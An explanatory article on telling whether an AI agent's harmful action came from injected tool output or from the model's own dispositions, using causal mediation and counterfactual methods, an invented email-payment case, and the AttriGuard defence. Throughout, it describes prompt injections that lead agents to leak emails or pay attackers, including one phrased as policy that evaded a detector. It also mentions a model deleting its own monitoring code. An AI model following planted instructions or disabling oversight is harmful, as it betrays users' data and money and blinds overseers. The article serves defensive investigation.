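# Attributing an AI agent's harmful action to injected tool output or to the model's own dispositions

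## What is being asked when an agent causes harm

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account, web browser or payment system, by software that carries out the actions the model writes. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and any of them can plant instructions in it. When an agent reads such text and then causes harm, investigators want to know whether the text caused the action or the model would have done the same without it. The question involves both computer security and AI alignment, the study of whether models act as their developers and users intend. One approach borrows from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect on an outcome among the routes through which it acts.

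Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message, apparently from a supplier, includes a line telling whoever reads it to forward a private file to an outside address. The assistant writes the summary and forwards the file. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, released in January 2026 after the maker had fixed the fault, describes a similar result that security researchers produced in a commercial product. A request for a summary of recent mail let an attacker obtain the contents of dozens of other private messages.

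The assistant could have forwarded the file for any of several reasons. It may have followed the planted line. Its model may share files so freely that it would have sent this one without the line. Or the model may have misread its situation, for instance by mistaking the supplier's line for a request from the user, or the whole inbox for an exercise with no real consequences.

The repair depends on which explanation is right. If the planted line caused the action, the operator can quarantine text from outside senders so that it never reaches a model with the power to send files. Quarantine wouldn't fix a model with a general habit of sending files, which its developer would have to retrain. If the model misread the task, stating the task more clearly may be enough. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, considers a model that deletes the code monitoring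 it. A simple filter that holds destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough if the model was confused and trying to make the system faster, but a model that meant to escape oversight will find a way round the filter. The essay also collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent cause. In one, Gemini 3 Pro broke an explicit instruction to use only a particular tool after that tool had stopped working properly, and the violations ended once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

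More than one explanation can be true of the same incident, since an injection may succeed because the model mistakes the attacker's words for the user's. Asking the assistant why it acted doesn't help much. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model under an attacker's influence can produce a plausible justification after the fact.

### The agent loop and the shared context

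*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent runs, and other agents work in much the same way. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's message. The model reads the prompt and writes either a final answer or a tool call, a request such as "open this file". If it writes a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

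He and colleagues put this in symbols. Before step $t$ the model has the context $H_t = (T, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$, where $T$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ the actions so far and $O_{1:t-1}$ the tool outputs so far. The model then draws its next action at random from a probability distribution that depends on that context, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. Two features of this loop matter for attribution. A sentence from the second tool output is normally still in the context at the twentieth step, unless the software has replaced a long history with a summary, so it can affect any action in between. Because the draw is random, the same context can also lead to a harmful action on one occasion and a harmless one on the next.

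"Tool output" here means any text that a tool, search or retrieval system returns to the agent and that enters the model's context. It arrives in the same stream of text as the user's request. The software labels each item with a role, and models learn in training to give some roles more weight than others, but nothing enforces the ranking. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases. A programmer can pass a customer's name to a database in a form that the engine will never execute as a command, whatever the customer typed. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate this weakness and should limit what an attacker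 could gain from it.

An indirect prompt injection, or injection for short, is a set of instructions that an attacker plants in tool output or retrieved text so that the agent follows them. Wording alone does not identify an injection. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Calculate 24 plus 76", which is a command when it follows "Execute this request" but only text to summarize when it follows "Summarize this note". An attacker can also write an injection without phrasing anything as a command. One injection that He and colleagues reproduce reads like a company policy under which, after a new colleague joins, someone must collect the messages from every channel and send them to an outside site for audit. This injection got past a detector built to catch them.

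Much of the research on the subject uses AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated environment to see whether the attacker's goal was carried out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is carried out.

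An ASR depends on both the model and the attack, and attacks can become less effective as models change. In 2024, AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in somewhat under a quarter of cases. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a trial of current models on ten AgentDojo tasks. The stock attack, a message that claims to come from the user and addresses the model by name, failed against all of them. Other planted text succeeded, and every model acted most often on an instruction attributed to some other person in the user's world. An ASR of zero against a familiar attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a different one.

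### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and some of the evidence on attribution comes from their internals. A transformer turns each token of the context into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each token position the "residual stream". Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added.

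A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. A head reads from the stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. The second part is a small network called an MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. If a line in the supplier's email affects the tool call the model is about to write, attention heads must have moved information from that line's positions to the position where the call begins.

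Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so information can bypass any single component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) stresses that every attention head has a bypass, made up of the stream itself and the other heads in its layer. These bypasses make it hard to isolate what one component contributes.

### Four separate questions

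"Was it the injection or the model?" runs together four questions, and an answer to one of them can leave the others open.

Did the content change the action? Answering this requires comparing what the assistant did with what it would have done without the supplier's line. Because the model samples its actions, the answer is the difference between how often it forwards the file with the line present and how often it does so with the line absent.

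One question is how the injected content had its effect. The line might work as a command, or it might work as false information, persuading the model that the outside address belongs to the user's accountant, so that forwarding the file looks like part of the job. Deleting the line would stop the forwarding in either case, so a large effect doesn't show which route the influence took. The route can also be described within the transformer, as the layers and token positions through which the influence passed.

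An action is authorized if the user's request permits it, whatever the source of its details. He and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to read a web page and then write to Alice if the page is in English and to Bob if it is not. The page determines who gets the email, and the user has agreed to that. But the user has not agreed to an email to Carol, even if text on the page leads the agent to send one. Authorization is harder to judge when a user says "complete the to-do list in this file" and an attacker can edit the file. The attacker's new item fully determines the action, but the user did ask the agent to do whatever the file lists. He and colleagues exclude such cases from the scope of their defence. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to agents with memory. An agent may have permission to store a document without having permission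 to treat it as an instruction later.

An action can also be unauthorized without an attacker being involved, as when an agent deletes files that nobody asked it to touch. The remaining question is what the incident shows about the model's disposition. *Model Incrimination*, a study of how to investigate models' motives, starts from the premise that a concerning action is not enough to establish malign intent, since confusion can produce the same action.

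### What a disposition is

A disposition is how a given model tends to act across a stated range of contexts, including contexts with no injection. The usual philosophical analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pairs a stimulus with a characteristic response, as when sugar is put in water and dissolves. In its simplest form, the analysis is that a thing has the disposition if and only if it would give the response if it underwent the stimulus. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, called this "simple indeed – but false" and credited the refutation to C. B. Martin. The analysis fails for things that would gain or lose the disposition when tested. Language models raise a related practical problem, because a model may act differently when its context looks like a test.

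An injection works only on a model disposed to follow it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) ran twenty office scenarios on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The harmful call never occurred without an injection, but it occurred in 12 of the 20 scenarios when the first tool output contained one. Rashidi then gave the same injections to Claude Haiku 4.5, and none succeeded. This was partly because Haiku resisted them and partly because it called fewer tools, so in some runs it never read the injected text. The samples are small, but they show why no one can divide the blame by percentages. Removing the injection lowers the rate from 60% to zero, and so does replacing the model with Haiku, so giving each factor full credit for the drop it causes would produce shares that add up to 200%.

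Larger comparisons also show that models respond differently to the same attack. Anthropic trains its Claude models to recognise and refuse injections in simulated web pages. It tested four of them in a web browser against the same automated attacker. Without further safeguards, the attacker succeeded between 8.0% and 13.8% of the time, depending on the model. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports substantial variation among 13 models from six providers under the same AgentDojo settings.

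An investigator can delete a paragraph from the context without changing anything else in it, but cannot isolate a disposition this way, because a disposition is a pattern in how the model responds to many possible contexts and has no location in the transcript. Retraining the model to remove one tendency may shift its responses elsewhere, and swapping in another model changes everything at once, as the Haiku comparison did. Investigators therefore have to infer dispositions from behaviour in many settings, but *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that outputs under a sample of conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. By the standard of *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), a measured disposition describes a model only to the extent that it recurs across different questions, framings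 and tasks. The forwarded file is good evidence that the assistant's model will sometimes follow a line like that one in a similar context. Only runs without the line can show whether it also leaks files unprompted.

### Two kinds of experiment

A counterfactual run repeats the agent's work with only one change, such as deleting the planted line. Investigators run each version many times and compare how often the harm occurs. For example, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) drew 30 responses for each version of a prompt in *Would This Change Your Answer?*

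In activation patching, an investigator records the model's internal state at some layer and position in one run and writes it into the same place in another run. If a state from a run with the injection causes the harmful call in a run without the injection, that state can carry at least part of the injection's influence.

Patching requires access to the model's internals, which the companies behind the strongest models rarely give to outsiders. Counterfactual runs require only the ability to query the model, a saved transcript and a copy of the files as they stood, though a run that involved live websites may be impossible to replay exactly. Both methods intervene, unlike tools that only read a model's internal states. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of these reading tools by giving one at a time to an AI predictor and asking it whether particular edits to a prompt would change a model's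 behaviour. The predictor did no better with any of them than a predictor that had only the transcript. Most of the behaviours tested were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools may do better on more complex behaviour. For now, Karvonen and colleagues treat causal claims based on reading tools as only suggestive.

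## A constructed case: an email assistant sends money to a stranger

A user asks an email assistant to pay the invoices that arrived this week. One message appears to come from a supplier, but an attacker has added a line saying that the supplier has changed banks and that whoever handles this invoice should send the full amount to the new account today. The assistant pays the other invoices correctly and sends $900 to the attacker. The case and its numbers are invented, so readers can follow every step of the calculation.

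Investigators first have to decide which outcome to count. Without the planted line, the attacker's account number appears nowhere in the inbox, so the assistant could hardly have paid that account. If they count only payments to it, the line will seem necessary for the harm even if the model readily pays strangers. To learn about the model's own dispositions, they should count any payment to someone the user does not owe. An inbox without the line could still prompt such a payment, for example through a charity appeal or a bill meant for another customer.

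### Two causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly affects. The graph for the assistant's whole job has three variables: the user's task, the tool output and the action. An arrow runs from the task to the action because a request to pay invoices makes payments more likely whatever the inbox contains. Another path runs through the tool output, since the request led the assistant to open the inbox, where it found the account number. Tool output is therefore a mediator, a variable through which some of a cause's effect on an outcome passes. This "task graph" suits the question of how far the user's request, rather than the text the assistant read, accounts for the payment.

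The "injection graph" starts from the planted line instead. Let $X$ be 1 if the line is in the email and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be 1 if money goes to someone the user does not owe. The mediator $M$ is an internal state of the model, say the residual stream at one middle layer, at the last token before the tool call. One path runs from $X$ through $M$ to $Y$. A separate arrow from $X$ to $Y$ stands for the routes that bypass $M$.

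In Pearl's structural causal models, each variable is a function of its causes and some random noise, here $M = f_M(X, U_M)$ and $Y = f_Y(X, M, U_Y)$. The model's disposition lies in those functions and is not a variable in either graph, so the injection graph can be used to divide the planted line's effect among routes, but not to divide responsibility between the line and the model.

### Dividing the effect of the planted line

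To measure the routes separately, investigators need runs in which the text and the model's internal state come from different versions of the email. $M(1)$ is the state that the injected email produces, and $M(0)$ is the state that the clean email produces. Investigators can give the model one version and use activation patching to overwrite its state with the one from the other version. Suppose they run each combination of text and state many times and record how often the assistant sends money to the stranger.

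| | Clean state $M(0)$ | Injected state $M(1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Injected text | 0.12 | 0.80 |

Call these rates $p_{00}$, $p_{01}$, $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$, where the first index gives the text and the second gives the state. The total effect (TE) is the change when the planted line goes in and everything downstream responds:

$$TE = p_{11} - p_{00} = 0.80 - 0.02 = 0.78$$

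The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the change when only the state takes its injected value and the text stays clean. The pure direct effect (PDE) is the change when the text is injected but the state keeps its clean value:

$$PIE = p_{01} - p_{00} = 0.08 \qquad PDE = p_{10} - p_{00} = 0.10$$

Together these account for only 0.18 of the 0.78. The rest is the interaction (INT), the part of the effect that appears only when the state and the other routes change together:

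$$INT = p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00} = 0.60$$

The phrase "natural indirect effect" has two meanings in this literature. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, introduced it with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To find the indirect effect, Pearl imagines withholding the drug while giving each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken on the drug. The cause stays off and only the mediator moves, which in the email case gives 0.08. VanderWeele, following earlier work by Robins and Greenland, calls that quantity the pure indirect effect, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out. In VanderWeele's usage, the natural indirect effect (NIE) keeps the cause on and sets only the mediator back:

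$$NIE = p_{11} - p_{10} = 0.68 = PIE + INT$$

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) also defines the natural indirect effect (NIE) with the cause on, and "NIE" has that meaning from here on. Two analysts using different definitions could report natural indirect effects that differ by a factor of more than eight, even with the same four rates.

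The share of the effect that passes through the state is 10% (0.08/0.78) if the interaction counts as direct and 87% (0.68/0.78) if it counts as indirect. More data would not resolve this difference, because both figures follow correctly from the same rates.

The choice is clearer once someone has a repair in mind. If engineers could keep the state at its clean value whatever the email contained, the rate of misdirected payments would fall from 0.80 to 0.12, so the NIE of 0.68 is the benefit of that repair. To find out whether the state can cause misdirected payments without a planted line, they would use the PIE, which is small. Blocking every route except the one through the state would reduce the rate from 0.80 to 0.10, a benefit of 0.70. The two benefits add up to 1.38, far more than the total effect, because each repair also removes the interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

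Pearl proved a general form of this relationship. The total effect of switching a cause on equals the indirect effect with the cause off, minus the direct effect of switching the cause back off. Here, switching it off changes the text from injected to clean while the state stays injected, so the direct effect is $0.10 - 0.80 = -0.70$. The total effect is therefore $0.08 - (-0.70) = 0.78$. In a linear system, reversing the switch only changes the sign of the direct effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

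*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes VanderWeele's full four-part scheme, which splits the pure direct effect into the effect of the cause at a chosen reference level of the mediator and a "reference interaction". The reference interaction is zero when the reference level is the value the mediator takes with the cause off. With the clean state as the reference, the email case therefore needs only PIE, PDE and INT.

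The size of the interaction also depends on whether effects are measured as differences or as ratios, which Pearl mentions as an alternative. On a ratio scale, the injected state multiplies the clean rate by 5 and the injected text multiplies it by 6. If these two effects multiplied, the combined rate would be $0.02 \times 30 = 0.60$. The actual rate of 0.80 is only a third higher, so an interaction that makes up most of the effect in differences looks modest in ratios. Anyone comparing interactions across studies has to check which scale each study used.

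### The assumptions behind the numbers

Statisticians call an effect identifiable when the available kind of data and the stated assumptions together determine its value. *Evaluating Causal Indirect Effects When Mediators Are Left-Censored* (Jiang, Hughes and Hejazi, 2026) lists the usual assumptions for identifying natural effects in a study of COVID-19 antibody treatments. Someone who can rerun a model has a large advantage over someone running a medical trial, though the advantage is not equal for every assumption.

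Consistency means that the outcome is the same whether a variable happens to have a value or is set to it. This nearly holds by construction for the text, since the model receives the same tokens whoever put them there. Investigators still have to define "no injection", because deleting the line, replacing it with a harmless sentence and removing the whole email may give different rates.

Consistency is harder to secure for the mediator. An investigator may want the mediator to be "the model's belief that the line comes from the user", but vectors at several layers and positions could represent that belief, and overwriting each might give a different result. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) adds a requirement for outcomes that mix two worlds. When the mediator takes the value it would have had in the other world, the outcome must be the same as if that value had been set directly.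 Patching meets this requirement once investigators have specified the vector, because a copied vector is the same as one written in by hand, but it doesn't help them decide which vector represents the belief.

Positivity requires every combination in the calculation to have some chance of occurring. Jiang and colleagues require that any mediator value possible without the treatment also be possible with it. Ordinary logs of the email assistant would fail this test. The preceding context determines the model's state, apart from small numerical differences, so the injected email always occurs with its own state and never with the clean one. No quantity of logs will contain the combination behind the 0.12. Patching can create that combination, but the model never reaches it by itself, so later layers may be responding partly to the mismatch.

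Three further assumptions rule out confounding, meaning that no outside factor influences both cause and outcome, both cause and mediator, or both mediator and outcome, making them move together. The first assumption could fail in logged data if attackers aim their emails at assistants with access to large accounts. Reruns avoid this problem because the investigators decide whether the line is present and leave the rest of the inbox unchanged. Patching does the same for the mediator because the investigators also choose the state.

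Randomizing the cause alone would not be enough. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, the most common way of estimating a direct effect, can be biased. They also showed that even a crossover trial, in which each person experiences both exposure and non-exposure, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. For the email assistant, such a trial would mean running each inbox with and without the line, which gives the rates 0.02 and 0.80 but neither of the mixed rates.

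#### Cross-world independence

The most disputed assumption connects two situations that cannot both occur. Andrews and Didelez write it as

$$Y(x, m) \perp M(x') \quad \text{for all } m$$

where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of" and $x'$ differs from $x$. In the email case, how an inbox would respond to the injected text with its state set to $m$ must tell us nothing about which state the same inbox would have had with clean text. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure this. It remained the most controversial of the assumptions in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026).

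Andrews and Didelez show how it can fail when there is no ordinary confounding. They consider knee replacement surgery, which may improve quality of life partly by increasing walking speed. Suppose some people carry a gene that damages the natural knee and also makes surgical wounds scar badly. Without surgery, the gene slows their walking. With surgery, the gene no longer affects walking because the joint is artificial, but the scars reduce quality of life. With or without surgery, the gene never affects both walking speed and quality of life by separate routes, so a standard check for confounding would not detect any. But the gene does link the walking speed a person would have without surgery to the quality of life the same person would have with surgery.

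The same thing can happen with inboxes. Suppose half of them contain a genuine overdue notice, and treat the internal state as either "payment due" or "no payment due". In clean runs, the state is "payment due" only for inboxes with a notice. In injected runs, it is "payment due" for every inbox. Investigators then patch the state during injected runs. When they patch it to "payment due", the assistant sends money to the stranger in 90% of runs on inboxes without a notice and 30% of runs on inboxes with one, where the real creditor often gets the payment instead. When they patch it to "no payment due", the assistant sends money to the stranger in 10% of runs on both kinds of inbox.

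To find the rate for injected text with a clean state, an investigator should give each inbox the state it would have had in a clean run. The rate is then 30% for inboxes with a notice and 10% for the rest, an average of 20%. An investigator who knows only averages would find a rate of 60% with "payment due" and 10% with "no payment due". Clean runs produce each state half the time, so the standard formula gives 35%. The error comes entirely from ignoring that the inboxes with a "payment due" state in clean runs are the ones where that state leads to less harm under injection.

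Patching can avoid this error. The investigators record the clean state of a particular inbox and write it into the injected run of the same inbox, so they observe the mixed outcome directly, without assuming independence. Andrews and Didelez report that Robins and Greenland thought checking the assumption would take a "crossover trial without carryover effects", in which everything returned to its earlier condition between the two exposures. Pearl likewise remarked that one would have to test the same patients twice. Such trials are rarely possible with people, but they are routine with a language model if the investigators restore the same context and files before every run. If they patch in an average state, or a state from a different inbox, they must assume independence again.

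When nobody can intervene on the mediator for each individual, the natural effects are still identifiable without the assumption if the direct effect is the same at every value of the mediator. That is far from true here, because the injected text adds 0.10 with a clean state and 0.70 with an injected one. Analysts can also report bounds, the full range of values that the data allow. In simulations based on the knee example, Andrews and Didelez found that the standard formula missed the direct effect on a yes-or-no outcome by up to 0.04 under plausible settings, a relative error of almost 70%. The bounds ran from −0.42 to 0.57, so they did not show whether the effect was positive or negative.

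*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) takes another approach, defining direct effects through interventions on the cause instead of the mediator. It divides the cause into one component that acts only through the mediator and another that acts only through other routes. A planted line is unusually easy to divide. Investigators could keep the claim that the supplier has changed banks and remove the demand to pay today, or do the reverse, without changing the model's internals. Rerunning the agent on each version would show what each phrase does. To interpret the results as direct and indirect effects, investigators would still have to show that each phrase acts only through its supposed route.

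#### Earlier actions

The agent's own behaviour can create a problem that rerunning the model does not solve. Suppose the planted line leads the assistant to open an attachment it would otherwise have ignored, and the attachment contains a convincing letter from the bank. The letter is then an effect of the planted line and a common cause of the internal state (the mediator) and the payment (the outcome). Andrews and Didelez explain that natural effects are generally not identifiable when such a variable exists, even if investigators have measured it.

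The two runs are also hard to compare in practice. Once the assistant has opened an attachment in only one of them, the transcripts no longer line up, and a state recorded late in one may have no counterpart in the other. Investigators could keep the runs aligned by holding past actions fixed, but the measured effect would then exclude any influence the line had through the attachment. Or they could let each run continue freely and measure the line's total effect, without separating the part that came through the attachment. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step of a failed run and compares the distributions of outcomes, with a rule for handling the confounding that occurs when the run continues from the changed step. Its validation used synthetic cases with known answers.

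### Would this payment have gone astray anyway?

All the effects so far are averages over many runs, but an investigation usually concerns one payment. The relevant quantity is the probability of necessity (PN): given that the planted line was present and the money went astray, the probability that it would not have gone astray without the line. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, derived the range of values that data allow. Let $p_1$ be the rate of harm with the line and $p_0$ the rate without it. If the line's presence is unconfounded, as it is when investigators randomize the content, then

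$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

With the email assistant's rates of 0.80 and 0.02, PN lies between 0.975 and 1, so the planted line was almost certainly necessary. For a different assistant with rates of 0.40 and 0.30, PN could be anything from 0.25 to 1.

To see why that range is so wide, suppose the randomness in a run comes from one of 100 equally likely settings. The assistant with rates of 0.40 and 0.30 sends money to the stranger in 40 settings with the line and in 30 without it. If the 30 are all among the 40, only 10 of the 40 harmful runs needed the line, and PN is 0.25. If none of the 30 are among the 40, every harmful run with the line needed it, and PN is 1. The line would then also have prevented harm in the other 30 settings. Each run tests its setting either with the line or without it, but not both, so rerunning the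 assistant can't show how much the two groups overlap.

If we also assume that the line never prevents a misdirected payment, the range shrinks to its lower end. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It can fail even for an attack designed to cause payments, because a clumsy injection can make a model suspicious enough to withhold a mistaken payment it would otherwise have made.

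The lower bound equals $1 - 1/RR$, where $RR$ is the relative risk, $p_1/p_0$. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a relative risk above 2 as a criterion of legal responsibility. Without confounding, a relative risk that high guarantees a PN above one half. The email assistant's relative risk is 40. With $p_1 = 0.40$ and $p_0 = 0.30$, it is only 1.33, which is too low to show that the line was probably necessary, though it probably was if PN lies near the top of its range.

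A low upper bound on PN can be grounds for clearing an attacker of most of the blame. Suppose instead that the model sends money astray in 70% of clean runs and 80% of injected ones. Out of 100 settings, at least 50 must then lead to harm both with and without the injected line, so at most 30 of the 80 harmful injected runs could have depended on it. PN lies between 0.125 and 0.375, so this payment would probably have gone astray without the line.

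These ranges assume that the investigators know both rates exactly. One misdirected payment in 50 clean runs gives an estimate of 0.02 but is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.11. At that rate, the lower bound for the email assistant falls from 0.975 to about 0.86. More runs would reduce this uncertainty but would not narrow the gap between the bounds. Causal knowledge about mediators and other variables can sometimes narrow that gap, and *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (2026) derives tighter bounds from it. The paper also covers outcomes with more than two values, which would let investigators distinguish between paying the attacker, paying the wrong customer and paying nobody.

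Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding the planted line to a clean run that ended without harm would have caused harm. Its lower bound is $(p_1 - p_0)/(1 - p_0)$, which epidemiologists use to measure a population's susceptibility to a risk factor. For the email assistant, the range is 0.796 to 0.816. Investigators can learn more about the model's disposition to follow planted text from sufficiency than from necessity, because sufficiency concerns runs in which nothing had yet gone wrong.

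### Replaying the random draws

Having the complete model isn't enough to calculate what would have happened. The sampler, the software that picks each token, does so at random according to the model's probabilities, and those probabilities don't determine how the same random draw would have turned out if they had been different.

Suppose a sampler draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and misdirects the money in injected runs when $u$ is below 0.40. In clean runs, it could do so either when $u$ is below 0.30 or when $u$ is above 0.70. Both rules give a 30% rate in clean runs, so no experiment on rates can distinguish them. Yet the planted line was necessary in a quarter of the harmful injected runs under the first rule and in all of them under the second. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives a similar example with four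 outcomes, in which one sampler switches from the observed outcome to one that has become less likely, even though the observed outcome's probability has not changed.

To exclude such odd results, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition they call counterfactual stability. The observed outcome may give way to another only if the other's probability has risen relative to it. One sampler that meets the condition uses the Gumbel-max trick. For every possible next token $v$, it draws a random number $g_v = -\log(-\log u_v)$, where $u_v$ is uniform between 0 and 1. It adds this to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest sum:

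$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v \,\{\log p_v + g_v\}$$

Over many draws, this reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. It also separates the randomness from the model, so investigators can keep every $g_v$, delete the planted line, recompute the probabilities and see which tokens are chosen now.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built this into two small open models. They stored the state of the random number generator at every step, because reusing only the seed can assign the random numbers to different tokens when inputs differ in length. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same method to student writing. It changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise to produce a version that stays close to the original. After a real incident, investigators may have only the transcript. *Gumbel Counterfactual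 Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer noise values that could have produced the observed text. Many sets of values fit, so the result is a distribution over possible alternatives.

Replaying noise makes it possible to ask about one particular run, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed sampler. Oberst and Sontag prove that counterfactual stability implies monotonicity when the cause and outcome are both yes-or-no. If the payment depended on a single draw, a counterfactually stable sampler would therefore put PN at Tian and Pearl's lower bound, which is 0.25 for the assistant with rates of 0.40 and 0.30. That answer would come from the choice of sampler, which Oberst and Sontag say data cannot test. A real payment involves many draws, each changing the context for the next, and stability at every token does not guarantee monotonicity for the payment as a whole.

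Investigators who have the deployed software's code and recorded noise can replay its sampling to establish what that software would have done. But if its sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in vocabulary order, merely reordering the vocabulary could change the result without changing the model's probabilities, so the result reveals little about the model. Common settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens also remove the guarantee of stability, as Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge.

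Researchers have proposed other ways to handle the choice. Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, describe a family of alternatives and select among them by a numerical criterion, such as the lowest variance in the estimated effects. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calculates bounds that cover all compatible mechanisms. It warns that loose bounds compound over many steps until they are of little use, so it adds assumptions to tighten them. Loose bounds could also be a problem when analyzing an agent's run, which has many steps.

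For agents, the same token can also mean different things in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. Replaying the token-level noise from the first scene in the second favours option 2 again, although the player chose it the first time out of caution. An email assistant that picks payees by number from a list would have the same problem if deleting the supplier's email renumbered the list. The paper instead classifies actions by meaning, for instance as cautious or bold, and applies counterfactual reasoning to those classes. This method needs only sampled outputs, but its results depend on how the investigator defines the classes.

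For most incidents, it is safer to report the bounds. When the rates are as far apart as 0.80 and 0.02, PN stays between 0.975 and 1 whichever sampler is used.

### The planted line and the model

The remaining comparison is between the planted line and the model that read it. Suppose investigators run the same inbox through a second model that resists injections well, again with and without the line.

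| | Line absent | Line present |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's own model | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Resistant model | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The rate of misdirected payments is 0.79 higher in the incident's situation than with the resistant model and a clean inbox. Changing only the model adds 0.01, and changing only the inbox adds 0.02. The other 0.76 appears only when both change. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an extreme case from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither does anything without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the treatment works.

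Any division of the 0.76 depends on the order of the comparison. If investigators change the model first and the inbox second, they credit 0.01 to the model and 0.78 to the line. In the opposite order, they credit 0.77 to the model and 0.02 to the line. Shapley values, which *Causal Agent Replay* uses for interactions between steps, average over all possible orders. Here they assign 0.39 to the model and 0.40 to the line. The rule is consistent and its shares always add up to the total, but the near-equal split comes from the rule, since the same four rates would also support either of the lopsided divisions.

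The table is more useful when investigators read the individual rates. The top row shows that the assistant's model rarely misdirects money unprompted but usually does when it reads this line. Either removing the line or replacing the model would have prevented nearly all the misdirected payments, so the operator can choose based on cost or do both.

The shares also depend on which model the investigators choose for comparison. If the second model's rate with the line present were 0.50 instead of 0.03, the Shapley share of the assistant's own model would fall from 0.39 to about 0.16, even though the incident would be the same.

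## AttriGuard: rerunning an agent with weakened tool outputs

Comparing runs with and without a planted line requires knowing which line the attacker planted. Software that guards an agent while it works doesn't have this information, since any message in the inbox could be hostile. AttriGuard, a defence that He and colleagues published in March 2026, instead weakens all the tool outputs. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard queries the same model again with a reworded version of those outputs. The call goes ahead only if the second query produces an equivalent call. AttriGuard doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models.

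### How a call passes or fails

Suppose the email assistant is about to send $900 to the attacker's account. AttriGuard intercepts the call, and an auxiliary language model rewrites the tool outputs in up to three stages. The first turns structured data that resembles a tool call into ordinary sentences, such as "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X." The second puts instructions into the third person, so an order to send a report becomes a remark that the text calls for sending one. The third weakens justifications, so a statement that the task requires a payment to A becomes a report that the text claims such a payment is relevant. The main experiments used only the first two stages.

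The assistant's model then receives the user's request, the rewritten outputs and its own past actions, unchanged, and proposes a next call. Keeping the past actions fixed makes the two runs comparable, because a fresh run might open the emails in a different order for reasons unrelated to any attack.

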